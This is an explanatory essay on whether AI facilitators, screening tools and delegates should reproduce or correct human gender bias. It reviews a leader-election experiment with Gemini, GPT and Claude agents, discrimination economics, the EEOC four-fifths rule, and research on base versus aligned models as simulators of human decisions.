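# Should AI Tools for Teamwork and Hiring Reproduce Human Bias or Correct It?

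## What the question is and the terms it uses

AI systems increasingly take part in decisions that people make about one another. They run meetings, sort job applications, and sometimes speak or vote in a person's place. People making these decisions often favour some groups over others for reasons unrelated to the task, and a language model can learn the same bias from what people have written. A tool's designer therefore has to decide whether the tool should reproduce this bias, counteract it, hide the information that triggers it, or improve the discussion and leave the decision to the participants.

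Suppose a team of four has to pick a leader in a workplace chat tool. Ruth has the best record on this sort of work, but she posts little and hedges when she does. Martin posts often and sounds sure of himself, but he is somewhat worse at the task. Suppose also that teams like this one tend to prefer men when names and pronouns are visible. Someone asks the tool's assistant whom it recommends.

Mirroring means reproducing the choices people actually make, biases included. A mirroring assistant answers "Martin" because he is the person this team would most likely elect. Correcting means building a tool so that its output counteracts an observed human bias, and a correcting assistant answers "Ruth". The designer can have the model weigh only each member's record on the task, or can build in an allowance for the tendency to underrate women. These methods give different results when the record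 is thin, because someone has to choose how large the allowance is.

An identity-hiding assistant replaces each member's name and picture with a neutral label, such as "Bear" or "Cat", and removes pronouns before the team votes or a model reads the transcript and recommends someone. This removes some identity cues, meaning information that reveals a person's group. Writing style can also be a cue, however, and Martin's confident tone remains in the transcript. A fourth kind of assistant would recommend nobody. It might ask each member for reasons, ask Ruth whether she would be willing to lead, and then leave the team to vote.

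In *To Mask or to Mirror*, Qian, Tsai and colleagues (2025) built an experiment around nearly this situation, using a survival exercise called Lost at Sea. They use "masking" to mean both correcting bias and hiding identity cues, which can cause confusion. Correcting bias and hiding those cues can conflict, because an assistant that makes an allowance for women has to know, or guess, which group members are women.

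### Three roles for an AI mediator

An AI mediator is an AI system that stands between people who are deciding something together or about one another. The assistant in Ruth's team is a facilitator, which takes part in a group discussion to guide it but has no vote. *The gender bias that won't die* (Bhatia, 2026), an article for the research-recruitment company Prolific, describes such systems already facilitating meetings, moderating discussions and synthesizing what a team has said. A facilitator influences the group through what members hear. It can call on one person before another, leave a point out of the summary, or name someone when asked.

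A screening tool scores, ranks or recommends job applicants. A familiar example is CV-ranking software, which might score 400 applications against the job description and show the recruiter the top 20. If nobody opens the other 380, the ranking has determined the outcome for those applicants, even if the employer thinks of it as advice.

A delegate speaks or votes for a particular person, or plays that person in a simulation. Qian and colleagues created simulated delegates by giving a language model a real participant's demographic details, survey answers and group discussion transcript, then having it vote as that participant would. Such a delegate might play a 66-year-old retired sales team leader from the UK, to use Bhatia's example.

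### Group bias and its causes

Group bias is a difference in treatment that follows people's social group rather than the quality the decision is supposed to be based on. To apply this definition, we have to say what that quality is. In Ruth's team it is skill at the task, so if men and women are equally skilled but men win most of the elections, the difference follows the group. The definition is harder to apply to hiring because the quality is something like "would do the job well", which an employer can usually observe only for the people it hired.

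Economists sort such differences by cause, and a simple example shows how the causes differ. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination*, a 2022 paper, models an employer who gains from hiring a qualified worker, loses from hiring an unqualified one, and does neither by hiring nobody. If the gain is 1 and the loss is 2, hiring an applicant who has probability p of being qualified has an expected payoff of p − 2(1 − p), or 3p − 2, so the employer should hire whenever p is above two-thirds.

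One cause of bias is dislike, as when a manager turns down a better-qualified woman because he would rather not work with women. Economists call this taste-based discrimination, and the basic model goes back to Gary Becker in 1957. *Screening and Information-Sharing Externalities* (2020) models the dislike as a cost to the firm of employing anyone from the disliked group. If that cost is 0.5, the chance of being qualified that a candidate from the group needs to be hired rises from two-thirds to five-sixths. A woman with an 80 percent chance of being qualified is then rejected, while a man with a 70 percent chance is hired.

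The standard objection to this theory, which *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) credits to Kenneth Arrow, is that it neglects competition. A firm that pays for its prejudices should lose ground to one that does not. But in later models, where finding a job takes time and effort, prejudice among some employers can lead all employers to offer different terms to equally productive people. A tool trained on the hiring records of an unprejudiced firm may therefore still learn from the effects of its competitors' prejudice.

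Another cause is inference from group averages, or statistical discrimination, which Edmund Phelps modelled in 1972. An employer who cannot check applicants' programming skill prefers an applicant from a group with more trained programmers. The employer does this to fill a gap in the evidence about the individual, not out of dislike. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* defines statistical discrimination at the level of individuals as a case in which two people with the same observable evidence but different identities receive different estimates of their productivity and so different wages.

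Suppose an employer correctly believes that 50 percent of applicants from group A and 30 percent from group B are qualified. One applicant from each group gets the same test result, which qualified people achieve four times as often as unqualified people. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the applicant from A an 80 percent chance of being qualified and the applicant from B about 63 percent. If the employer requires a two-thirds chance, it hires the applicant from A and rejects the applicant from B, despite their identical results. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* models an employer with correct beliefs like these and payoffs that don't include dislike of either group. This employer's best hiring rule still generally violates one or more of the common measures of fairness.

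Employers can also apply the same formula with a mistaken belief about a group's average. A recruiter might mark down graduates of a certain college in the belief that most of them are weak, when in fact they do as well as anyone. In the group B example, suppose the employer believes that 30 percent of the group are qualified when the true figure is 50 percent. The applicant's real chance of being qualified is 80 percent, but the employer computes 63 percent and rejects someone it would have wanted. Escudé, Onuchic and colleagues (2025), in *Misperception and informativeness in statistical discrimination*, treat such misperceptions as a source of pay gaps between equally skilled populations, separate from differences in how much employers can observe. Better evidence makes the wrong belief matter less. If qualified people passed the test twenty times as often as unqualified people, the employer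 would compute nearly 90 percent for the same applicant, enough to be hired. In their model, better evidence also reduces the advantage of a group that employers had overrated.

Dislike and mistaken belief plainly fall under the definition of group bias. Accurate inference is disputed because the employer judges the right quality as well as the evidence allows, but the applicant from group B still loses the job over other people's qualifications. A log of past decisions does not show which of the three causes was at work, since each produces the same record of a rejected applicant from group B. A model trained on the log therefore learns the rejections without learning what caused them.

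### How a language model comes to carry the pattern

Most of a language model's behavior comes from training it to predict text. Developers gather an enormous collection of writing and cut it into short pieces called tokens. The model takes in a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next one. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Mathematically, it lowers the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to that token. After enough repetitions, the model continues a text much as people would.

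The training procedure does not separate knowledge from prejudice. If 70 percent of the sentences about a newly chosen leader continue with "he", a model minimizes its average error by giving "he" a probability of 70 percent, so training pushes the model toward that figure. This happens whether the 70 percent reflects who was good at leading, who got the chance to lead, or whom writers found it natural to imagine as a leader.

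A base model is a model that has only been trained to predict text. Companies seldom offer base models to customers, because a base model may continue a question with more questions as readily as with an answer, so they train it further. In one widely used method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, and a second model learns to predict their choices. Training then shifts the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. An aligned model is one that further training has taught to give answers people approve of. The people who compare answers tend to disapprove of those that pick a leader by sex, so an aligned model gives fewer such answers.

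Approval and fairness are slightly different targets, though. Someone comparing two answers cannot see that the model has recommended men in seven of the last ten similar cases. Training may also correct answers where gender is explicit but leave biases that depend on subtler cues, such as a confident tone. In their review of earlier work, Qian and colleagues note that aligned models may defer to the user or over-correct, and that training which reduces biased output often makes a model imitate people less faithfully.

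They also use "alignment" to mean how closely a group of models matches the human group it imitates, especially in electing the same leader. A model that is aligned in the training sense could do badly on this measure precisely because people approve of its answers.

### The selection-rate ratio

The simplest way to see whether a screening tool treats groups differently is to compare their selection rates. The selection-rate ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool passes 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, the rates are 0.3 and 0.5, and the ratio for women is 0.6.

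In the United States the conventional threshold is 0.8, and the women's 0.6 falls below it. The threshold comes from 1978 guidelines by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the law against job discrimination. Under the guidelines, as they appear in the federal code (EEOC, 2024), enforcement agencies will generally take a rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact".

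This is a rule of thumb, and the guidelines allow exceptions in both directions. A ratio below 0.8 may not count as adverse impact when the numbers are small, or when a recruiting drive has made one group's applicants unusual. If a tool passes 3 of 10 women and 5 of 10 men, the ratio is again 0.6, but passing one more woman would raise it to 0.8, which meets the threshold. A ratio above 0.8 may still count when the difference is significant in both statistical and practical terms. A tool that passes 4,200 of 10,000 women and 5,000 of 10,000 men has a ratio of 0.84, but chance will not explain the gap. A ratio above 0.8 may also count when the employer has discouraged a group from applying, because the ratio leaves out people who never applied.

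The EEOC is now withdrawing the guidelines. According to the National Law Review, the agency's regulatory agenda scheduled the final rule for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. Because the ratio is simple division, it will remain usable as a measure, whatever legal weight it keeps.

### What people do and what they should do

Descriptive questions are about what people do or would do, and normative questions are about what they should do. A ratio of 0.6 is a descriptive fact about what a tool did. Whether the employer should change the tool is a normative question, and the answer depends on why the rates differ and what the employer owes applicants.

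Someone who asks "Whom do you recommend?" may want a forecast or advice. If they want a forecast, the right answer is Martin, and answering "Ruth" would be a mistake about this team. If they want advice, the right answer is probably Ruth. Qian and colleagues make the same distinction between "simulation alignment", which is matching human behaviour, and "outcome alignment", which is reaching better results by some normative standard.

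The two are easy to confuse. A company might run a descriptive test of its screening tool by checking how often the tool's choices match those its recruiters made last year. If the company then reports the match rate as the tool's accuracy, it assumes, without saying so, that the recruiters chose well, and a tool that corrected their biases would score lower.

The normative question also has more than one possible standard. In Ruth's team, an obvious one is the best score on the task, but members might also reasonably want a leader they will actually follow, or want to make the choice themselves. The standard also depends on the tool's role. A facilitator serves the whole group, a screening tool serves an employer but affects applicants who never asked for it, and a delegate acts for one person. If that person would have voted for Martin and the delegate votes for Ruth, the person has a complaint,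 no matter how good a leader Ruth would have been.

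## The leadership experiment in which some models copied human bias and others did not

In a real experiment with teams like Ruth's, Qian and colleagues ran 187 online elections in which groups of four chose a leader, then had language models play the same people and vote again. They concluded that some models reproduce the human preference for male leaders, while Anthropic's Claude compensates for it. There is fair evidence that at least one model copies the bias, but the evidence that Claude chose better leaders is much weaker than it looks because of how the experiment scored the simulated leaders.

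### The task and its earlier results

In Lost at Sea, people imagine they are adrift on a raft with ten salvaged items, such as a mirror, a container of water and some maps of the Atlantic. They judge which items matter most for survival, and researchers score their answers against those of a panel of survival experts. The researchers can then compare the group member who scored best with the one the group wanted as leader.

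The closest forerunner of the online experiment is Born, Ranehill and Sandberg's *Gender and Willingness to Lead* (2022), first circulated as the working paper *A man´s world?* (2018). The working paper reports that the economists placed 580 students in Zurich in 145 teams of either three men and one woman or three women and one man. Each student ranked the ten items alone, and the team then talked face to face for ten minutes. Members then rated from 1 to 10 how much they wanted to lead the team through a similar task set in a desert. The two who most wanted to lead became candidates, and the other two voted to choose between them.

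Men rated their willingness to lead at 7.27 on average, and women at 5.63. The most common answer was 10 among men and 1 among women. Women were also less willing to lead in teams made up mostly of men (4.6) than in teams mostly of women (6.0). The difference between men and women shrank by 64 percent when Born and colleagues adjusted for how many votes participants expected to get.

Based on the reported rates, men led about 92 of the 145 teams, or 63 percent, though they made up 51 percent of the participants. Only a third of the teams elected the member who did best on the leader's task, while choosing at random would have picked that person about a quarter of the time.

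Bhatia writes that decades of research found no measurable difference between men's and women's scores on Lost at Sea, but the men in Zurich did slightly better, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. This explains little of the men's greater willingness to lead. When Born and colleagues compared men and women with the same rank in their teams, the gap in willingness fell only from 1.63 points to 1.58.

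### How the online election worked

Qian and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, most of them in the UK and the rest in the US. After they excluded groups in which someone dropped out, 748 people remained. Each group had two members who used "he/him" pronouns and two who did not. Nearly all of the members who did not were women.

Participants were randomly assigned to one of two conditions. In 88 groups, members made a profile with a name, a picture and pronouns. In the other 99, the software gave each member a neutral animal alias, much as some employers remove names from job applications.

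The task was shorter than in Zurich. Participants picked the more useful item in each of five pairs. They discussed their choices by text chat and rated their willingness to lead from 0 to 10. The two members with the highest ratings became the candidates. Everyone then ranked the other three members, and the rankings determined which candidate won.

The leader answered five new pairs on behalf of the group, and the result helped set everyone's bonus, which could reach £4 on top of a fixed £9. Everyone else answered the same five pairs, so the researchers could tell afterwards whom the group should have elected to get the highest score.

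### The optimal leader gap

The optimal leader gap is the best member's score on the leader's task minus the elected leader's score:

gap = S(best) − S(elected)

Qian and colleagues attribute the whole gap to self-exclusion if the best member was not one of the two candidates, and to peer-exclusion if the best member was a candidate but lost. The averages for the two causes therefore add up to the average gap.

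Suppose Ruth and Martin are in a group with Tom and Priya. On the leader's task, Ruth scores 5 out of 5, Tom 4, Martin 3 and Priya 3. Martin rates his willingness to lead at 9, Tom at 7, Ruth at 5 and Priya at 3, so the candidates are Martin and Tom. The group elects Martin. The gap between Ruth's score and Martin's is 2 points, or 40 percent, and all of it is self-exclusion because Ruth was not on the ballot.

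If Ruth had rated her willingness at 8, she and Martin would be the candidates, and Martin would win again. The gap would still be 2 points, but it would now count as peer-exclusion.

The formula can count some bad voting as "self-exclusion." In the original version, the voters also passed over Tom, who would have left a gap of only 1 point, yet the formula attributes the whole loss to Ruth's reluctance. The gap also depends on how far apart the scores are. If all four members had scored 3, the gap would be zero whoever won, and a group that voted at random would look as good as one that judged its members perfectly.

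### What the human groups did

Men won 57 of 88 elections (65 percent) when names and pronouns were visible, and 54 of 99 (55 percent) when participants used aliases. Men and women did about equally well on the leader's task (3.21 and 3.14 points out of 5 in the identified groups), so the excess of male leaders in those groups fits the definition of group bias.

In the identified groups, the average gap was 14.5 percent, with 5.0 points from self-exclusion and 9.5 from peer-exclusion. Under aliases, peer-exclusion fell to 4.2 points and self-exclusion rose to 6.5, for a total of 10.7. This makes sense if an alias changes how voters see a candidate but not how candidates see themselves. Under aliases, men still rated their willingness to lead higher than the others did (6.44 versus 5.62).

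The votes show the same pattern. In most groups, voters chose between a man and a non-man. Men won 50 of these 76 contests when names were visible and 41 of 75 under aliases.

Bhatia reports that, in the surveys, some participants said they had adjusted their votes because they expected the member they thought most competent to lose. One of the researchers called gender a "coordination mechanism", meaning that voters used it to guess whom others would back. Nobody was paid for backing the winner, and a poorly chosen leader could cost everyone money. But if people do vote this way, hiding gender removes the signal they use to coordinate, even when none of them privately thinks men lead better.

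These results need some caution because Qian and colleagues tested each condition against an even split but did not test the conditions against each other. Only the identified groups differed significantly from an even split. A standard comparison of 57 in 88 with 54 in 99 gives a p-value of about 0.15, so a difference this large would occur fairly often by chance even if aliases had no effect on who won.

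The top scorer also may not be the best leader, because five questions with two options each are a short test. The score of someone with a two-thirds chance of getting each question right would vary by about one point from one set of five to the next, which is about as much as the participants differed from one another. Some of the 14.5 percent is therefore probably luck that no voter could have foreseen, rather than ability that the group wasted. This does not affect the male surplus, which is a count of who won.

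### Building the simulated groups

Qian and colleagues created a simulated delegate, or agent, for each participant. They used each company's newest small model as of April 2025: Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google, GPT-4.1 Mini from OpenAI and Claude Haiku 3.5 from Anthropic. They also tested Gemma 3, a Google model that anyone can download, and reported its results separately.

The prompt gave the agent the participant's age, sex, ethnicity, country and work status. It also included the participant's survey answers about survival experience, leadership experience, appetite for risk, and whether men or women make better leaders. The agent then went through the experiment in order. It answered the first five pairs, read the discussion, rated its willingness to lead, ranked the other members and answered the leader's five pairs. Each new prompt included its earlier answers.

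Each agent read the transcript of the real group's discussion instead of talking with other agents, because in early trials the discussions that models wrote went in directions that the human ones had not. In the identified condition, the transcript showed names and pronouns. In the alias condition, each agent was told the sex of the person it was playing, but the transcript identified the others only by animal aliases. The researchers also reran the alias groups without giving the agents personas.

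Every model had instructions to behave realistically as its assigned person and not to use knowledge that person would lack. At the voting stage, it also had to pick the member most likely to do well. Any difference between the models therefore came from how each responded to the same instructions, not from instructing one to copy people and another to correct them.

### Gemini, GPT and Claude in each condition

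Qian and colleagues call Gemini and GPT "mirrors" because the models' groups often elected the same person as the human group. A random pick from four members would match 25 percent of the time. Gemini's groups matched 46.6 percent of the time when names were visible. GPT's groups also matched more often than chance, but Claude's did not.

| Voters | Men elected, names visible | Men elected, aliases | Men elected, no persona | Gap, names visible | Gap, aliases | Gap, no persona |
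|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 57 of 88 | 54 of 99 | – | 14.5% | 10.7% | – |
| Gemini | 54 of 88 | 57 of 99 | 58 of 99 | 10.7% | 9.3% | 11.3% |
| GPT | 44 of 88 | 58 of 99 | 53 of 99 | 8.0% | 9.5% | 10.3% |
| Claude | 50 of 88 | 72 of 99 | 51 of 99 | 2.0% | 4.2% | 6.1% |

Gemini fits the label best. When names were visible, its groups elected nearly as many men as the human groups did, and their gap divided much as the human gap did, with 4.3 points from self-exclusion and 6.4 from peer-exclusion. GPT's groups matched individual human choices more often than chance, but GPT fits the label less well because its identified groups elected men exactly half the time and so did not reproduce the human bias the experiment studied.

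A match is also weaker evidence about voting than it seems. A simulated group that put forward the same two candidates as the human group and then tossed a coin would elect the same leader half the time. Gemini's 46.6 percent could therefore come largely from predicting who would volunteer, which the survey answers about risk and leadership make easier, rather than from reading the discussion as the humans had.

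Claude's agents came closest to people in willingness to lead. In the identified groups, the gap between men and others was 1.20 points for humans, 0.82 for Claude, 0.69 for Gemini and 0.37 for GPT. If Claude compensated for a human bias, it did not do so at this stage.

Under aliases, Gemini and GPT matched the human result more often than chance only when the humans had elected a man. Qian and colleagues suggest that the transcripts still contained cues, such as confident language, that the models associate with leadership and with men. Without personas, agreement with the human groups disappeared.

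### Did Claude choose on merit?

Qian and colleagues interpret Claude's 2 percent gap as a sign that its agents elected the most competent candidates. That would be surprising, because the agents could not see one another's ability. They voted after reading what the humans had said, and each agent then answered the leader's questions separately.

So it matters whose scores are used to calculate the gap. Qian and colleagues must have used the agents' own scores. If they had used the real participants' scores, the best performers in a given group would be the same whichever model was voting, but in the appendix they differ from model to model. Men and non-men tied for the top score in 32 of the 88 identified human groups (36 percent), but in 82 of Claude's 88 (93 percent).

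They tied because they gave much the same answers whomever they were playing. They averaged about 2.8 out of 5, compared with 2.5 for a coin toss, and the standard deviation of their scores was about 0.4, compared with about 0.9 for humans. (The appendix labels these figures as standard errors, but with so many participants they can only be standard deviations.) *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) reviews other evidence that simulated respondents understate the variety of real opinion and cluster near the median.

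When nearly everyone has the top score, nearly any leader is "optimal". In the identified groups, the standard deviation of scores was about 0.8 for Gemini and 0.6 for GPT, so humans, Gemini, GPT and Claude rank in the same order on spread as on the gap. For Claude, the spread rose from about 0.4 with names visible to 0.5 under aliases and 0.6 without personas, and the gap rose with it, from 2.0 to 4.2 to 6.1 percent. Qian and colleagues attribute the worse results under aliases to the loss of identity cues, but the wider spread of scores would have raised the gap even if the agents had voted the same way.

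A rough calculation shows how much of the 2 percent this could explain. Suppose Claude's agents scored 2, 3 or 4, in proportions that match their average and spread, so that about four in five scored 3. If a group of four such agents chose a leader at random, the leader would score about 0.2 points below the best member on average, or 4 percent of the maximum score. The same calculation for people gives about 0.9 points, or 18 percent. By this estimate, Claude's groups did about 2 percentage points better than random choice, and the human groups did 3 to 4 percentage points better.

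Claude's agents elected different people than the humans did, a finding that does not depend on the scores, and none of this shows that they copied the human bias. But disagreeing with a biased group does not necessarily correct its bias. Gemma's groups also agreed with the humans less than the other models' groups did, and they still had a gap of 12.5 percent. Gemma's simulated men outscored its simulated women, 4.23 to 3.69, a difference in ability that the real participants did not show.

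A better test would score each elected leader by the real participant's result. If the people chosen by Claude's agents outperformed those chosen by their own groups, the claim about merit would have solid support. Qian and colleagues do not report the gap this way.

### Claude's shift towards men under aliases

Claude's groups elected men 57 percent of the time when members were identified and 73 percent of the time when they used aliases. Qian and colleagues suggest that seeing a name or pronoun prompts the model to compensate for bias, and that without this cue it falls back on patterns that associate leadership with men. If so, hiding identity could help human voters but make an AI system's choices worse.

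Part of the shift happened before any vote. Among Claude's agents, the gap in willingness to lead between men and others grew from 0.82 points with names visible to 1.33 under aliases. As a result, 25 of the 99 ballots under aliases had two male candidates and only 2 had none, compared with 11 and 5 of the 88 ballots with names visible. Voters had no influence over this change, and blindness to gender cannot explain it, since each agent still knew the sex of the person it was playing.

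The votes also changed, though less clearly. When a man faced a non-man, Claude's agents elected the man in 39 of 72 contests with names visible and in 47 of 72 under aliases. With numbers that small, the difference could easily be chance. The two conditions also involved different people and conversations, so the aliases were not the only thing that changed.

Isolating the effect of the label requires keeping the conversation fixed and changing only the names. Li, Liu and Feng (2025), in *From Single to Societal*, came close to this with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They gave agents prepared answers to hard science questions, half of them right and half wrong, and told each agent to keep or revise its answer after reading the others'. In one illustrative comparison, the group was 8.4 percent more likely to adopt an answer from an agent labelled "woman" than from one labelled "man".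 In a separate persuasion task, agents labelled "man" were the least likely of any gender to change Gemini's position.

A visible gender label can push a model in the opposite direction from the human voters in Lost at Sea. This makes the proposed explanation for Claude more plausible, though Li and colleagues did not test it on Claude. Their results also make it harder to sort models into mirrors and correctors, because they found this effect in earlier models from the two companies whose systems Qian and colleagues classed as mirrors.

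### How far the results reach

The three main models in the experiment date from April 2025 or earlier, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of the election with newer ones. Qian and colleagues chose small versions and expected larger ones to imitate people more closely. They also used a single prompt template, which they had revised about ten times on part of the sample. While revising it, they found that the models agreed less with the humans when the prompt put too little emphasis on staying in character. A company that wrote a different prompt might therefore find that the same model votes differently.

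Newer evidence on related tasks suggests that the format of a request still affects how models treat gender. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (Kazemi, Popli and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models, including GPT-5.1, with a survey of 695 people in the US, India, Kenya and Nigeria. When asked directly who usually does a job or household task, the models gave answers that tracked the survey. When asked for a script or story about a person doing it, with gender unmentioned, six of the eight shifted significantly towards male characters. For the countries outside the US, the shift was strong when the prompts were in Hindi, Swahili or Yoruba, but small and not significant when they were in English. This resembles Claude's behavior under aliases, although writing a story is a very different task from electing a leader.

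In such studies, the size of an effect is less dependable than its direction. Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, gave models the circumstances of real participants in a survey experiment on how accurate people judge information to be. The models reproduced several of the human effects in the right direction, but the sizes of those effects varied from model to model. A company could reasonably use a result like Gemini's as a warning that a team may favor men, but not as a prediction that the team will do so 61 percent of the time.

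The election was also an easy setting. Participants were strangers with a few pounds at stake, and they could look up answers during the task. Every group had equal numbers of men and non-men, but the Zurich experiment found that a team's gender balance affects how willing women are to lead it. The agents only read finished discussions, so the results bear on how a model judges a group, not on how it would change one. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) have since put models into live discussions as facilitators.

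### Mirroring for simulation, correcting for mediation

Qian and colleagues do not conclude that one kind of model is better. Someone simulating a group, for instance to test new voting rules before using them on people, needs agents that make the choices people would, including the biased ones. Unusually fair simulated voters would hide the problem the rules are meant to solve. Qian and colleagues think correcting bias can be desirable in mediation, where an AI system helps a group decide, but they advise against using such systems in sensitive settings like hiring panels until researchers understand these effects better.

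This rule makes sense for a tool with one purpose, and it explains why Gemini's agreement with the human groups is good for a researcher but bad for Ruth. However, Bhatia points out that the same system may need to serve different purposes at different times, and that a model can't reproduce a biased choice and correct it in the same answer.

A manager might ask the assistant in Ruth's team for a forecast and, a minute later, for advice. The assistant may also need the forecast to give useful advice. If it cannot predict that the team will overlook Ruth, it has no particular reason to ask for her view before the vote. Qian described a similar order for the research program to Bhatia, saying that researchers have to find out whether models can notice such patterns in a group before they can use models to improve the outcome.

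It may therefore be better to choose between mirroring and correcting bias for each request than for the tool as a whole. An assistant could label one answer as a forecast and another as a recommendation, but the model would have to switch reliably when asked. Qian and colleagues leave this to future work and suggest looking at prompts, further training and system design. In their experiment, models given identical instructions as voters agreed with the human groups to very different degrees, which suggests that a designer would have to test the switch in each model before relying on it.

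## The case for tools that reproduce how people behave

A designer who can switch a tool between mirroring and correcting human bias still needs a reason to choose mirroring, because it leaves a known bias in place. There are at least four such reasons. A tool that copies people can forecast what they will do, represent an absent person faithfully, leave a group's values unchanged, or show people a bias they had missed. Each reason can hold even if the others fail, and they support quite different tools.

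### Forecasting people's mistakes

As Qian and colleagues pointed out, a planner who tests a new voting rule on simulated teams needs voters as biased as real ones. Similarly, a simulation can show whether removing names from CVs would help only if the simulated recruiters are influenced by names. This point is narrower than the US government's claim that correcting models makes their output false, because it applies only when someone has asked what people will do.

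Alignment may make models worse at this kind of forecasting. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of models, each with a base model and an aligned model from the same developer, on how well they predicted 10,050 decisions that people made in games lasting several rounds. In these games, people bargained over a sum of money or the price of an item, or decided whether to trust a seller or cooperate with a partner.

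The researchers did not ask the models to write anything. They gave each model the rules, the player's role and everything that had happened so far, and ended the prompt at the point where the player's decision would appear. They then read off the model's probabilities for "accept" and "reject" as the next word and computed:

p(accept) = P("accept") / (P("accept") + P("reject"))

If a model gives "accept" a probability of 0.54, "reject" 0.36 and everything else 0.10, its predicted chance of acceptance is 0.54/(0.54 + 0.36), or 60 percent. Shapira and colleagues correlated these predictions with people's actual decisions, counting an acceptance as 1 and a refusal as 0. In each pair, the model with the higher correlation won.

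The study excluded comparisons in which either model put too little probability on the decision words or both models predicted poorly. Of the 235 comparisons left from a possible 480, base models predicted better in 213 and aligned models in 22. Base models still won by about five to one when both models in a pair received the same prompt format. In the bargaining and price games, they won about 95 percent of comparisons across ten wordings of the prompt, including one that told the model to predict a human and one that told it to play a selfish person.

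The result reversed in simpler settings. Aligned models won 57 of 71 comparisons on games that people played only once, and 62 of 90 on choices between two lotteries. Within the bargaining game, they won 61 to 32 in the first round but lost 82 to 4 from the second round on. Shapira and colleagues suggest that people facing a simple, isolated choice often make roughly the textbook choice, which aligned models predict well. Once players have a history, they bluff and retaliate, and the people who rate a model's answers tend not to approve of either.

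A standard result about reinforcement learning from human feedback shows how this could happen. In the ideal case, training multiplies the base model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the answer's reward:

P(aligned) ∝ P(base) × exp(reward / β)

Here β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. Suppose a base model gives a player a 60 percent chance of cooperating after a bad offer and a 40 percent chance of retaliating. If the reward for cooperating is higher than the reward for retaliating by β, the chance of cooperating rises to 80 percent. If the difference is 2β, it rises to 92 percent, which leaves an 8 percent chance of retaliating, though people retaliate 40 percent of the time.

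The direction of the result is convincing, but there is less independent evidence than the count of 213 to 22 suggests. Qwen models supplied 97 of the 235 comparisons, and every model was tested on the same human decisions. Correlation also ignores the overall level of the predictions. A model that put every player's chance of accepting 20 percentage points too high would have the same correlation as one that got the level right, and levels matter a great deal to a planner studying group bias. Shapira and colleagues also did not test for group bias. A leadership election is a single vote that follows a conversation, so it is unclear which half of their result applies.

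*SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models on a wider range of behaviour, and base models did much worse. The benchmark combines 20 datasets of survey answers, moral dilemmas and economic choices, and a model has to predict what share of a population chose each option. A perfect prediction scores 100, and one no better than an even split scores 0. For example, if people divide 80–20 and the model predicts 70–30, it scores roughly 67 because it has covered two-thirds of the distance from an even split. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, while the best base model scored 15.9. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and scores rose with model size, so current models may do better.

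The advantage of aligned models depended on how much people agreed. Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their aligned versions and found that alignment raised scores by up to 40 points on questions that nearly everyone answered the same way, but lowered them on the questions that divided people most. The benefit disappeared at about 0.8 on a scale of disagreement from 0 to 1, which is a split of roughly 76 to 24 on a question with two options. In the leadership experiment, men won 65 percent of elections when names were visible. If the benchmark's pattern also holds for votes, alignment would make models worse at reproducing a result that divided.

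More recent models tend to choose kinder, safer or more socially approved answers than the people they simulate in surveys. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models*, found this by giving models the demographic profiles of real people and comparing the models' answers with the answers those people gave. The average shift across 18 models was small, at 0.027 on a scale where moving everyone from the least to the most benevolent of four options would count as 0.75. It was larger, at 0.066, on questions about avoiding harm.

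The range of people a model can play matters more to a planner than the average. Li, Wang and colleagues rewrote the profiles to describe selfish people who tolerate harm, and tested them on three models. The models' answers to questions about harm, helping others and social approval still did not fall below the human average. The researchers did not ask the models to play a prejudiced recruiter, but a model that cannot play an unkind person may well have trouble with that role too.

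One can object that mirroring human behavior is a fine aim for a simulation, but that the available models do not achieve it. Hu and colleagues advise against relying on simulated people where mistakes could cause harm, and worry that replacing real participants would deprive marginalized groups of a chance to shape decisions that affect them.

Li, Wang and colleagues offer a partial answer, which is that a predictable error can be removed. They put each question to the model twice, once with a profile and once with a neutral prompt, and adjust the probabilities:

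adjusted P(answer) ∝ P(answer with profile) / P(answer with neutral prompt)^α

Suppose a model gives the kinder of two answers a probability of 70 percent with the profile and 80 percent without it. Setting α to 0.5 lowers the 70 percent to 54 percent, and setting α to 1 lowers it to 37 percent. For the model Qwen3-32B, an α of about 0.5 brought all six categories of question close to the human average, while an α of 1 pushed several below it.

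But Li, Wang and colleagues could tell 0.5 was about right because they had the human answers. A planner testing a voting rule that nobody has used has no such answers. The planner could choose α using elections under the old rule and hope the same value works for the new one. That seems good enough to narrow ten rules down to two, but the planner should then try those two on real teams.

### Speaking for someone who is absent

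If Tom sends an AI delegate to a meeting and it votes for Ruth when he would have chosen Martin, it has cast a vote in his name that reflects the designer's standard instead of his preference.

An AI delegate can represent a person faithfully without copying everything they would say. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) define a good representative as one that leads the group to an outcome worth the same to its members, on average, as the one they would have reached with the real person. They argue that judging a delegate by how closely it copies the person is too strict, because a person's style may not affect the decision. It can also be too lenient, because small differences may grow over several rounds of discussion.

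Jarrett and colleagues tested whether AI models could stand in for people in group discussions. In the discussions, three to five people in the UK looked for common ground on political questions, such as whether to adopt a universal basic income. Each person wrote an opinion, an AI mediator drafted a statement for the group, each person criticized the draft, and the mediator revised it. The researchers trained models on the critiques of 1,828 participants and then had them write critiques on behalf of 462 others. In one case, a participant supported a wealth tax but worried that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The larger trained model wrote a critique that made the same point, while the smaller one wrote only that it agreed with the draft.

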